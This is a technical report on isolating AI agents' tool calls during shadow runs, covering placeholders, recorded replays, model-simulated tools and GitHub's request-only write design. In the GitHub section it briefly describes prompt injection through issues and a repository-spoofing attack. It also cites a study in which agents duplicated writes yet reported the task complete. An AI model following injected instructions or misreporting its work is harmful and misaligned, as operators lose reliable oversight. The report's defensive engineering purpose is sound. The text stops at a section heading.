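# Side-effect-free execution environments for AI agents in shadow runs

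## What a shadow run is and what has to be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and then choosing its next step. Some tools only look things up, while others change something, for example by issuing a refund, editing a customer's record or sending an email. A company that wants to hand such work to an agent often tries it out in a shadow run first. The agent handles real cases, but nothing it does takes effect, and people or the existing system still do the actual work. Staff can then compare the agent's handling of each case with their own.

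The last condition is the difficult one. An agent is useful because it changes things, and whoever sets up the trial has to remove the changes while keeping the situation in which the agent would have made them.

### How an agent acts

Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside services. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how Claude uses tools, and agents built on other models work in much the same way. The application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema describing the inputs it accepts. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a refund of 80 euros on a given order. The application runs the function, adds the output to the conversation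 and sends everything back. The model then makes another call or gives its final answer. The full record of steps, calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

This loop allows a shadow run because the model never runs anything itself. Its calls normally pass through the company's own code, which can decline to carry them out. The model receives a tool's schema and results but not its code, so it has no direct way to tell if the application invented a result, though an implausible one may be a clue. Some tools are exceptions. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the application normally receives the call and its result together, after the tool has run. A company can leave such tools out of a shadow run, but it cannot intercept their calls.

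### Why throwing away the answer is not enough

Shadowing is older than language models. GitHub developed the small library *Scientist* (2015) while rewriting the code that controls access to its repositories. For each real request, Scientist runs the old and new code in random order, compares the answers, logs any mismatch and returns the old answer. If the new code crashes, the user never notices. GitHub used live traffic because real data contain faults that nobody thinks to put in a test, and users come to rely on how the old system handles them.

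This is harmless because the new code only returns an answer, which Scientist discards. GitHub uses the library only for reads and warns against using it on code with side effects.

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) applies a stricter version of the same idea to a controller that recommends how freely an agent should use its tools. During the trial, the live system draws its action at step $t$ from its usual policy, $a_t^{\text{exec}} \sim \mu(\cdot \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history so far. The controller computes a recommendation from its own inputs, $a_t^{\text{shadow}} = g_{\widehat{\pi}}(x_t)$. The software logs the recommendation but keeps it out of everything that feeds the live action, so changing the recommendation would not change the live action's probabilities.

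A company could shadow a refund agent by asking it for the next move at each point in a clerk's handling of a case, recording the answer, and then showing the agent what the clerk did. This is safe and cheap, but the agent always continues from the clerk's work. If it would have refunded the wrong order at its second step, it sees the clerk's correct refund by the third, so the test doesn't show what the mistake would have led to. Testing a whole trajectory requires giving the agent the results of its own calls, including calls that nobody carried out.

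Official guidance does not yet fully reflect this. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, part of the agentic AI lens, its collection of good practice for building agents, puts shadow tests at the top of a pyramid, above unit, integration and end-to-end tests. In a shadow test, the team copies real traffic to the new version, runs it in parallel with the one in service, and compares outputs without serving the new version's responses. According to AWS, this catches behaviour that a staging environment cannot reproduce. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* lists skipping shadow tests among the common issues, and expects teams at the fourth of five maturity levels to shadow every significant release.

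Those instructions deal with the response to the user. Neither AWS page explains how to keep the new version's tool calls from taking effect, and withholding a reply does not stop a refund that the agent issues before replying. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI*, an online essay, is more specific. It places shadow traffic between replays of recorded tasks and a canary release, in which the agent gets real powers over a small share of the work. It advises teams to suppress side effects by running the agent's calls against mocked or read-only endpoints, but it does not specify what a mocked endpoint should return.

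### Which effects anyone can undo

A side effect is any change that a call leaves outside the agent's conversation, such as a stored record, a payment, a sent message, or a used-up quota. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formalizes this distinction by representing the agent's state at time $t$ as a pair $(E_t, W_t)$, where $E_t$ is what the agent has in its context and $W_t$ is what its actions have changed in the world. Cutting the conversation off at an earlier point rolls back $E_t$. Whether $W_t$ can be rolled back depends on the actions. Some leave it unchanged, some have an exact inverse, some have only a compensating action that leads to an acceptable state, and some have neither an inverse nor a compensating action.

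Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, work with five classes and tie each to a test of recovery. Applied to customer service, they come out roughly like this:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, the agent's own authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change | Saving a reply as a draft; changing a field in a record that keeps its history |
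| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, known cost | A payment, if the terms for reversing it are clear |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking a customer's account |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Sending an email |

The payment does not fit neatly in its row. Waghmare and Sufi caution that an action's consequences are not necessarily bounded just because a refund or delete operation exists. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the company can try to charge the card again, but by then the customer may have cancelled it.

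Record changes are also harder to undo than they look, because other people keep working on the same records. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, somebody else then edited a different paragraph, and a rollback to the saved copy wiped out the second person's work in all four test files. In another, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, and the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These small constructed tests show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. They still count against letting a shadow agent write and cleaning up afterwards, because in a shadow run somebody else is by design working on the same case.

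Estimates of how often agents do things that nobody can undo depend on whether one counts tools or calls. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools, and put 115 of them, or 21.5%, in R4. These draft ratings are unreliable. When Sufi went through a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were higher. In a sample of 998,481 calls from Anthropic's customers, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where mistakes are easier to reverse than in customer support emails.

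Tool labels only partly help separate reads from writes. MCP lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these markings with their own ratings for 481 tools. Twelve of the tools marked read-only were rated as having an outside effect, ten of them in R4. A shadow run that allows every tool marked read-only would allow those twelve too.

### Effects that people forget

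Reading an email can change the mailbox. *Fetch store and search* explains that the ordinary fetch command in IMAP, a common protocol for getting mail from a server, marks the message as read. The mark is stored in the mailbox, so every device that uses it shows the message as read. A shadow agent working through a support inbox could mark every message as read, so that the clerk overlooks them and customers get no answer. A variant of the command that includes the word PEEK fetches the same text without marking the message as read.

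Web requests that count as safe can also have side effects. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, defines a safe method as one that amounts to a read-only operation, but adds that the server may still log the request or keep statistics. The HTTP standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, gives more serious examples. The logs might fill up and crash the server, and a click on an advertisement will often charge the advertiser's account. Under the standard, the client did not request these effects and is not accountable for them, but a shadow run that sends such a request can still cause the advertiser to be charged.

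A shadow agent also adds load, since each order it looks up is one more query on the live database. If it shares an access key with the staff for an outside service that allows a fixed number of requests a day, the agent's reads use up requests that the staff need. GitHub reports that even Scientist's simple comparisons reduce performance, and advises teams to introduce experiments slowly and end them once they have gained confidence.

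Some changes set off others. An edit to a ticket, for example, may alert the colleague on duty. Waghmare and Sufi's convention rates a change with an incidental notification by how recoverable the change itself is, so a restorable edit can stay in R1 even though nobody can unsend the alert. That is too lenient for a shadow run. Sometimes a vendor keeps such an effect on purpose. Plain, which sells customer-support software, has a test mode in which its agent does not reply to customers but still records the questions it could not answer from the company's documentation. Once a second conversation raises the same question, a task appears for the staff. The task is useful, but it changes somebody's real workload during a test.

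Finally, a request to an outside service can itself reveal information. Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026), in *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, give the example of an agent on the user's device that asks for the weather at the user's doctor's office and so sends the weather service the office's coordinates. In preliminary tests on a prototype smart-home agent, they found that most tool calls exposed personal or sensitive information in the request alone. One prototype is weak evidence of the proportion elsewhere, but any agent that calls outside services can leak information this way. Blocking writes does not prevent this, so the application has to intercept the call before it is sent.

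### A refund in five calls

For example, a shop has charged a customer twice for an 80-euro order, and an agent handles the complaint in five tool calls. The table compares what the agent receives in live operation with what it receives if the application lets reads through but intercepts every write and returns a placeholder, a fixed answer such as "status: ok".

| Call | Result in live operation | Result with the writes suppressed |
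|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | Two charges of 80 euros | Two charges of 80 euros |
| 2. Refund 80 euros | A refund number | "status: ok" |
| 3. Write the refund number in the ticket | Confirmation | "status: ok" |
| 4. Email the customer | Confirmation | "status: ok" |
| 5. Read the order again to confirm | Two charges and a refund | Two charges, no refund |

Software for this kind of suppression is easy to find. In the example for *agent-shadow-mode*, a library for the Rust programming language, a call to charge a card returns "shadowed", and the real function, which would have returned "charged", never runs.

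The setup is harmless because no money moves and no email goes out, but it fails as a test at call 3, which needs a refund number the agent does not have. The agent may leave the number out, stop, or make one up. At call 5 it finds that the refund it has just announced to the customer does not exist. It might then issue a second refund, pass the case to a person, or report success anyway. None of these shows the company what the agent would have done live, where the refund would exist. Some live systems take a minute to show a refund, and a good agent should cope with that, but here the refund never appears. The setup also favours careless agents, because one that skips call 5 finishes without a problem, while one that checks its work finds a contradiction.

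The missing property is own-write visibility, which means that an agent sees its own changes when it next reads. In real work, the clerk is also handling the same complaint. If the clerk issues the refund between calls 1 and 5, the agent finds the clerk's refund at call 5.

Own-write visibility is one part of fidelity, which is how closely the conditions an agent encounters in a shadow run match those it would encounter live. Most setups cannot achieve perfect fidelity. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which describes tests on records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent, notes that rebuilding the exact state of the outside world can be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

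### Ways of making an agent harmless

Engineers have found several ways around this, and many setups combine them:

- The application catches each write and returns a placeholder, or a mocked tool with the same interface as the real one makes up an answer.
- The agent can only file a request for a change, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out.
- The agent connects with read-only credentials, so that the real system refuses its writes.
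- The real system performs a dry run: it checks and answers the request but does not store the result.
- The agent writes to a copy of the data, or to a temporary layer on top of it, which the company later throws away.
- The agent works against a behavioural clone, an imitation of an outside service that accepts the same requests and keeps its own records.
- A second language model writes the result that the tool would probably have returned.

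Three questions help in judging any of these setups. The first is what the agent finds when it reads after a write. In the refund example, this means whether call 2 returns a usable number and whether call 5 shows the money going back. The second is what somebody must build and keep in step with the real systems as they change. This integration work tends to increase with fidelity, since a placeholder takes minutes to write and a convincing imitation of a payment service takes much longer. The third is whose data the setup copies. Real complaints include real names, addresses and payments, and a copied database holds those of every customer, including the majority whose cases the agent will never handle.

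## Mocked tool calls: placeholders, recorded answers and AWS's ToolSimulator

When an application intercepts a tool call, it must still return something, or the agent cannot continue. The simplest reply is a placeholder. A replay system instead returns a recorded result from the real tool, and a model-based simulator generates a new result to fit the call. Before any of this, someone has to sort the tools into those that only read and those that write, because the application will pass a write to the real system if the tool is misclassified as read-only.

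### Sorting tools into reading and writing

If the application mistakes a write for a read, a customer may receive a real email. Mistaking a read for a write is less serious, because the agent gets a placeholder instead of, say, the order it looked up, and whoever reviews the run will probably notice. The application should therefore treat any unclassified tool as a write.

MCP's designers made the same choice. A tool's maker can label whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the labels are missing, a client should assume the worst on all four counts, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But many servers omit the labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply this assumption.

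The labels are also only hints. While the proposal was under review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server. As a compromise, the specification has clients treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets clients decide how much weight to give them. Nothing in the protocol stops a maker from marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, carries the same warning. Trusted makers can also get a label wrong.

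A cautious rule for a shadow run is to let a call through only if the company trusts the server's maker, the label marks the tool as read-only, the tool sends no data outside the company's own systems, and an employee has checked what it does. Every other call gets an invented or recorded answer. MCP's maintainers advise developers to rely on network controls or sandboxing, not labels, for anything they need to guarantee. In a shadow run, this means cutting the agent's software off from the payment service, so that a refund tool let through by mistake fails instead of paying out money.

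When the maintainers wrote in March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by label, so somebody has to build this filter. A company that runs both the agent and the servers could record its own classification in a free-form field that the protocol provides. The MCP version announced on 28 July 2026 should also make interception simpler. It removes sessions, so each request is independent, and in the published example the tool's name appears in a header. A program between the agent and the server could use that name to decide which calls to stop.

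A test mode may not mock tool calls at all. Workato sells software for automating office work, including agents called genies. Workato's *Agent Studio Test mode* describes the mode as a live, isolated environment, but the genie's skills run against the connected systems. If the skill for requesting leave is connected to the production HR system, a test submits a real leave request. Workato advises builders to connect the skill to a sandbox first or be ready to reverse whatever it creates. Test mode also uses the builder's credentials instead of the employee's, so a question about remaining leave returns the builder's balance. If the builder has wider access than the employee, a test could succeed where real use would fail.

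### Placeholders

Mukunda Rao Katta wrote the *agent-shadow-mode* library after one of his agents sent 140 emails in 12 minutes. He had tested the agent's loop in isolation but not in the full process with real data, where it failed to stop. In the library's Python version, the developer registers each tool with a wrapper. When the agent calls a tool in shadow mode, the wrapper writes the tool's name, its inputs and the time to a log file and returns a placeholder without running the tool. To go live, the developer changes one setting, and the wrapper then runs the real tools and keeps logging.

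Katta acknowledges the wrapper's limits. The wrapper never runs the tool, so it cannot return the tool's real result, and an agent whose next step depends on that result may act differently than it would live. If the application calls a function directly instead of going through the wrapper, the function runs for real. The wrapper also cannot separate reads from writes within a single tool. For example, a tool might look up a customer's record and create one when none exists. Intercepting that tool withholds existing records from the agent, and letting it run can create new ones.

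For now, shadow mode intercepts every registered tool, though Katta plans a mode in which tools tagged as reading run for real. In the refund example, the agent today would get a placeholder at call 1 and never learn that the shop charged the customer twice. It might refund on the customer's word, or give up. If the developer leaves the lookup tools out of the wrapper, the agent reads the real order, and the run fails only at calls 3 and 5, as in the earlier table.

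The default placeholder may also lead the agent to infer that its actions do not count, because the text it receives as the tool's result repeats the tool's name and inputs and adds a field named "shadow" with the value true. The Python version accepts a function that builds a different reply from the tool's name and inputs, and the Rust version, documented in agent-shadow-mode's *Crate agent_shadow_mode*, takes the placeholder as an input to each call. Either would let a developer return something that looks like a real refund number, which would fix call 3. Fixing call 5 would amount to writing a small payment system, since it would take a function that records the refund and a lookup tool that reads that record.

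Another planned feature would take the log of a shadow run and carry out the recorded calls for real, without running the model again. This would be dangerous for the refund. By the time staff approve the log, the clerk has probably already refunded the customer, so replaying call 2 could pay the customer twice. Call 3 would put whatever number the agent got from the placeholder into the real ticket.

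Placeholders suit agents that finish deciding before they first change anything. For example, an agent that reads a complaint and assigns it to a department makes one write at the end, and the log holds everything a reviewer needs. Wrapping a tool takes one line of code and doesn't require copying a database. But the log contains the full inputs of every call, including the text and recipient of each email. The library adds every run to the same file, so that file needs as much protection as the mailbox.

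### What agents do when the outcome of a write is unclear

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies how agents work out whether a write took effect when it fails or appears to fail, a problem related to the missing refund at call 5. The study measured faults in tools, not shadow runs, but it is the best available evidence on how current agents check their own work.

Li built six simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, sending email and publishing posts, and tested nine models in 25,930 runs. The software introduced faults at chosen calls and recorded every action that took effect, so Li could count duplicates without relying on the agent's report. Every task included an instruction to perform each action exactly once. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate for six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and for two weaker ones, Microsoft's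 mai-code-1.1-flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the pooled figures because its runs were incomplete.

| What the agent was told | What had happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request timed out | The write took effect at once | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error | The write took effect at once | 8% | 47% |
| The request timed out | The write took effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% | 70% and 71% |
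| Success | The service received the request twice | 74% | 75% each |

The frontier models handled the first fault well because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they also checked, but they found nothing and sent it again. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this in general. Suppose a write times out at time $t_0$. The request is lost in one world and takes effect at $t_0 + \delta$ in the other. New records take time $\lambda$ to show up in reads, so every read gives the same result in both worlds until $t_0 + \delta + \lambda$. An agent that always finishes the task in the first world within time $T$ must resend the request by $t_0 + T$. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, it also resends the request in the second world, and the action happens twice.

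The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if the request arrives several times. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

These rates do not apply to shadow runs, because Li's agents mostly reacted to a timeout or an error, while an agent with a placeholder has received a confirmation and may check less often. The mechanism still applies, though. When a write's outcome was in doubt and the frontier models could check it against up-to-date records, they did so in 96% of runs. A second refund in the log of a placeholder run may therefore come from such a check, and a reviewer should look at what the agent had just read before counting it as a mistake. The placeholder also hides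 how a real service would respond. In Li's billing service, as in many real ones, refunding an already refunded charge returns an error, whereas the wrapper would return "status: ok" again.

Li tested a wrapper that told the model when an outcome was unknown and said that the wrapper would check before any repeat. In runs with a delayed write, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol asked a human operator for help 3% of the time with this wrapper, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. This is one model under one kind of fault, but it suggests that wording a developer adds to a tool's result, which could include a field such as "shadow: true", can change what an agent does next.

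Li also found that in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Staff who judge a shadow run by the agent's closing summary would miss most of these errors, so they have to read the tool calls.

### Recorded answers

A replay system returns real results recorded earlier instead of calling the real system. One example is Shadow, a program for comparing two versions of an agent. Despite its name, it mostly works from recordings. According to Shadow's *Sandboxed deterministic replay*, the program stores each result from an earlier trajectory under the tool's name and a fingerprint of the inputs. When the new version of the agent makes a call with the same name and inputs, it gets the stored result. This costs nothing to run and needs no access to the company's systems. If everything else stays the same, two replays give identical output, so any difference between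 runs comes from the agent.

Recorded answers require a recording of earlier tool calls, which a company that has never used an agent for the job does not have. A clerk who handles a complaint on screen leaves no list of tool calls and their results. The method is therefore more useful for testing the second version of an agent than the first.

Suppose an older version of the refund agent handled the complaint correctly, and the company kept the recording. The new version reads the same order and refunds the same 80 euros, so calls 1 and 2 match, and it receives the refund number that the payment service issued in the recorded run. At call 3 it writes a note in the ticket. If the note reads "Refunded, no." where the old one read "Refund issued, number", the inputs differ and the lookup fails. The email at call 4 is even less likely to match word for word. Exact lookup works for calls whose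 inputs are order numbers and amounts, but is unreliable for calls that contain free text.

Call 5 has the same name and inputs as call 1, but the order now shows a refund. A lookup by name and inputs alone cannot distinguish the two calls, so one of them gets the wrong answer unless the software also tracks the sequence of calls. Shadow's description of its lookup does not mention this tracking.

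For calls that nobody recorded, Shadow offers four policies:

- **Strict** stops with an error. Shadow's developers recommend it for automatic checks on code changes, where they count any unrecorded call as a fault in the new version.
- **Stub** returns a placeholder, so that the run can continue.
- **Fuzzy match** returns the result of the most similar recorded call to the same tool.
- **Delegate** passes the call to a function that the developer supplies, which could connect to a simulated service.

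Strict would stop the refund agent at call 3 because of the wording of a note. A placeholder is usually good enough for free text, since little depends on the confirmation that an email was sent.

Fuzzy matching is riskier than it sounds because it compares the names of the inputs and ignores their values. It uses the Jaccard distance, which for two sets of names $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

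A refund call has two inputs, the order and the amount. If the new agent refunds 800 euros on somebody else's order, the input names are the same and the distance is 0, so the agent gets the recorded confirmation of the correct 80-euro refund. The log still shows the 800 euros, but the agent continues as if nothing had gone wrong, and the test can't show whether it would have noticed the mistake. Harmless changes can produce a larger distance. Renaming a field from "order_id" to "id", which is Shadow's example of a change that ordinary software checks miss, leaves the two refund calls with one name in common out of three, so the distance is two thirds.

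Shadow can also run the company's own tool functions while blocking their network connections and any programs they try to start. It redirects file writes to a temporary folder but reads from the original files. If so, an agent that edits a file in one call and opens it in the next would see the old text, as it would with a placeholder. A refund function that has to contact a payment service returns an error. Shadow's developers call this a best-effort measure for repeatable tests and not a security boundary, so a company should not rely on it to contain real payment credentials.

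Recordings also preserve real data. The recorded order contains the customer's name and payments, and stays in the test files until someone deletes it. A recording holds far less data than a copied database, because it covers only the customers whose cases the earlier agent handled, but developers tend to share test files more freely than customer records.

### Answers from a second model

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2023) presents ToolEmu, an early example of using a language model in place of the tools. Ruan and colleagues wanted to find dangerous behaviour in agents without building every tool where it might appear.

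AWS released a tool of this kind, ToolSimulator, in April 2026 as part of Strands Evals, its toolkit for testing agents. Wang's *ToolSimulator* presents it as a way to avoid the risks of live calls and the rigidity of fixed answers. The full post, which HKU SPACE's *ToolSimulator* reproduces, illustrates the problem with an agent that searches for flights in one call and checks a booking in another. The result of the second call should depend on what happened before, which a fixed answer cannot reflect.

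The developer first registers each tool by giving its name, its inputs and a short description of what it does. The function can be empty because the simulator never runs it. Three optional settings shape the answers:

- A description of the starting situation, in ordinary language. AWS's example has flights from Seattle to New York at 8am, 12pm and 6pm, costing between 180 and 420 dollars, and no active bookings.
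- A shared label for tools that use the same underlying system, so that the answers of one can take account of calls to another.
- A schema for the result, listing the fields it must contain and the type of each.

According to Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* documentation, the simulator builds a prompt for each call from the tool's input and output schemas, the agent's inputs, the starting description and a list of earlier calls with their results. A language model writes an answer, which the software checks against the schema and returns to the agent. The software then adds the call to the list.

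The simulator's "shared state" consists of a description and a list of calls, and the model has to work out the current situation from them each time. No record changes from "paid" to "refunded", as it would in a database. A behavioural clone, such as StrongDM's working copies of office software, keeps actual records.

For the refund example, the company would first read the real order and write the starting description from it: two charges of 80 euros, no refunds. It would give the order, refund, ticket and email tools the same label. If the model draws the right conclusions, the run goes as follows:

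| Call | What the simulating model has to work from | What the agent should receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | The description | Two charges of 80 euros |
| 2. Refund 80 euros | The description and call 1 | An invented refund number |
| 3. Write the refund number in the ticket | The description and calls 1 and 2 | Confirmation |
| 4. Email the customer | The description and calls 1 to 3 | Confirmation |
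| 5. Read the order again | The description and calls 1 to 4 | Two charges and a refund with the same number |

Unlike a placeholder or a plain lookup, the simulator can give the agent own-write visibility. Because the agent reads a simulated order, it also doesn't see at call 5 the refund that the clerk issues in the meantime. This only works if the company simulates the reading tool along with the writing tools. If the order lookup went to the real system, the simulated refund would be missing again.

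By default, the simulator keeps only the last 20 calls for each shared label. If an agent issues a refund in its first call and then makes 20 more, the refund is no longer in the list at the next call. Every prompt still includes the starting description, in which there are no refunds, and the simulating model would no longer have any record of one. A developer can raise the limit, but this makes the prompts longer. The documentation also lists inconsistent answers as a known problem and advises developers to check that related tools share a label.

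The schema check covers only the format of an answer, so a refund of 80 euros on a 60-euro order would pass if the amount is a number. Many real payment systems refuse refunds above the original charge, and a company may require a manager's approval for refunds over a certain sum. The simulating model can apply such rules only if the description includes them or the model happens to guess them. Otherwise it may confirm a refund that the real system would refuse, and the test would not show how the agent handles a refusal. Setup is quick for a first test, as AWS says, but most of the work for a refund agent is describing how the payment system behaves and updating that description when the rules change.

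AWS's post does not compare simulated answers with those of the real tools, report how often the simulating model contradicts itself, or give any other measured results. OpenAI, by contrast, has measured the realism of simulated results for its coding agent. The post's flight example does not test the central claim, because its code registers a flight search and a booking-status check but no tool that makes a booking. The agent therefore never writes anything that a later call should reflect. The documentation has a better example, in which one tool sets a room's heating and another reads its temperature, but it also gives no results. AWS recommends adding a limited number of live tests for the most important paths.

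The documented settings also do not include the faults that Li studied. A developer can describe a starting situation, but there is no setting for a reply that gets lost after the refund has gone through, or for a request that arrives twice. The frontier models Li tested rarely made duplicates when nothing went wrong, so a shadow run without these faults would leave out the situations in which the models did make them.

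AWS suggests giving the simulator summary statistics of a table instead of the table itself, so that its answers resemble real data without access to individual records. This reduces the exposure of customer data but does not remove it. Summaries usually include the highest and lowest value in each column, and the highest refund in a small table is one customer's actual refund. In a shadow run the agent also works on a real complaint, so the simulating model receives the customer's name, order and email text in the tool calls. If another company hosts that model, the shop is sending it customer data during a test that was supposed to have no outside effects.

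## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent that can only request its writes

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can't change records itself, either in a test or live. It can only request a change, which a separate program with its own credentials makes after the agent has finished. A test only has to stop that program from writing. When a company instead tests an agent with placeholders, recordings or a simulator, it removes them after the test, and the agent's calls then change real records.

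GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, where people report problems as issues and propose code changes as pull requests. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, a project's maintainer writes a text file describing a chore, such as sorting new issues or finding out why an automated test failed. A compiler turns the file into a job for GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, and an AI agent does the chore. GitHub released the system as an open-source technical preview in February (GitHub, 2026) and moved it to public preview in June.

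GitHub chose this design for security. Agents read issues written by strangers, who can use them to trick an agent into spamming the project or leaking a password, an attack known as prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* therefore assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) rejects three simpler approaches. Banning all writes would limit the agent to giving advice, approving each write by hand would be too slow, and giving the agent broad write access would be too risky.

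The specification is a working draft of the software's requirements, so it is better evidence of the design than of how each release behaves. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, a limit of zero is invalid in one section but disables a tool in another.

### From request to write

Suppose issue 42 in a repository reports that a program uses more and more memory. A workflow starts an agent, which should open a new issue for the underlying bug and leave a comment for the reporter.

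The maintainer's file lists the kinds of change the agent may request and how many of each. The compiler creates one tool for each kind, so if the file allows only new issues and comments, the agent has no tool for closing an issue. The agent then runs in an isolated container with a token that can only read. The specification states the rule as

$$\forall t \in [t_{\text{start}}, t_{\text{end}}]:\quad P_{\text{agent}}(t) \cap W = \varnothing$$

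where $P_{\text{agent}}(t)$ is the set of permissions the agent holds at time $t$ and $W$ is the set of write permissions. The agent never holds a write permission during its run. Even the key for the language model sits in a separate proxy.

When the agent asks for a new issue, its call goes to the gateway, an MCP server in a container of its own. The gateway checks the call against the tool's schema, adds it as one line to a file and returns "success". No issue exists yet. After the agent finishes, its job uploads the file. A second job, which has write permission but no contact with the agent, downloads the file and takes each request through seven steps:

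1. It checks the format.
2. It compares the number of requests of each kind with the limit.
3. It cleans the text, for example by disabling mentions that would notify people the agent may not contact.
4. If the maintainer has listed permitted websites, it removes links to any others.
5. It checks that the agent may write to the target repository.
6. It replaces temporary identifiers with real issue numbers.
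7. It calls GitHub to make the change.

The job carries out the seventh step only if the request passes the first six. In the public preview, a separate job also scans the proposed changes for threats before the write job applies them.

The limit is all or nothing. If the maintainer allows three new issues and the agent requests five, the write job creates none, because the developers want to avoid half-finished results. Other failures don't stop the job. If it cannot post a comment, for example, it still tries the remaining requests.

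The gateway returns an error at once if a comment is longer than 65,536 characters or mentions more than ten people, so the agent can revise it. It also rejects a comment that consists only of the word "test", so an agent that tries out the tool does not use up its one comment. Other problems, such as a repository having issues switched off, appear only in the write job. By then the agent has finished, even in live operation, and cannot change its plan.

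The agent edits code in its own copy of the repository, so it can read its edits back and run tests on them before it requests a pull request. It can't read back the issues, comments or labels it requests.

The separation is also weaker for code. Since September, the specification has described an attack in which the agent creates a folder that passes for a different repository. This is possible because the server that handles pull requests holds a GitHub token and works in folders the agent can write to. Elsewhere, the same document describes the gateway as having no access to GitHub's interface. As one countermeasure, the compiler lists the genuine repository copies in advance, but the developers acknowledge that some risk remains.

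### Referring to an issue that does not exist yet

An agent that receives only "success" cannot refer to the thing it has asked for. The refund agent had this problem at call 3 of the placeholder test, where it needed a refund number. GitHub solves this with temporary identifiers. When the agent requests the new issue, it can attach a name of its own, such as aw_leak1. It can then write #aw_leak1 in the comment on issue 42, and the write job replaces it with the real number once it has created the issue. The write job rejects a request that reuses an identifier for something else.

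The same method works for at least one outside service, Atlassian's work-tracking software Jira. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a tool for creating a Jira issue that returns a temporary identifier, which the agent can use to comment on the issue or label it before it exists.

The gateway also returns an identifier for each request it records. The agent can attach that identifier to a later request as a condition so that, for example, the write job posts a comment only if it has created the issue. If a later request fails, the earlier changes stay in place because the system has no rollback.

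A shop could set up its refund agent in the same way with a custom job, which can call outside services. The agent would request the refund at call 2 and use a temporary identifier for the refund number at calls 3 and 4. The shop's job would have to fill in the real number and, because custom jobs do not accept conditions between requests, hold back the email if the payment service refused the refund. The simplest solution is a single job that issues the refund and then completes the ticket and the email.

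### Staged mode

To test a workflow, the maintainer adds "staged: true" to its file. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the workflow still runs in full, so the agent reads the real repository and requests its changes. The write job then skips every write and prints a preview in the run's summary. For a new issue, the preview shows the title, text, labels and assignees, and for a pull request it includes the changes to the code. The example with issue 42 runs as follows:

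| Agent's step | What the agent receives, live or staged | What the write job does later, live | What the write job does later, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read issue 42 | The report | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. Request a new issue, aw_leak1 | "success" | Creates the issue as number 57 | Prints the issue |
| 3. Request a comment that mentions #aw_leak1 | "success" | Posts the comment, which now mentions #57 | Prints the comment |
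| 4. List the open issues | No new issue | Nothing | Nothing |

The maintainer can also stage a single kind of output. For instance, one who trusts the agent's comments but not its code could preview the pull requests and let the comments go out. However, a staged result does not count as a success for requests that depend on it. If the comment on issue 42 is conditional on the new issue, and the maintainer has staged only new issues, the write job does not post the comment either. Without the condition, the comment would have no real issue number to refer to.

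All of GitHub's built-in outputs support staged mode, but in a custom job the protection depends on the maintainer's code. According to GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs*, the system sets the environment variable GH_AW_SAFE_OUTPUTS_STAGED to "true" in a staged run, and the job has to read it and print a preview instead of acting. In GitHub's example, the job checks the variable before sending a Slack message. Without the check, the staged run would send the message.

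For the shop, one line of code would decide whether a test pays out 80 euros. Leaving the payment credentials out of the staged workflow as well would be safer, because a job without the check would then fail. GitHub's Jira outputs already allow this, since they can produce their preview without credentials or contact with Jira.

The preview contains the full text of every write the agent requested. If the agent has read private material, the preview may include it, and anyone who can read the repository can read a public run's log. GitHub added this kind of exposure to the specification's list of threats in September.

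### Whether a staged agent sees less than a live one

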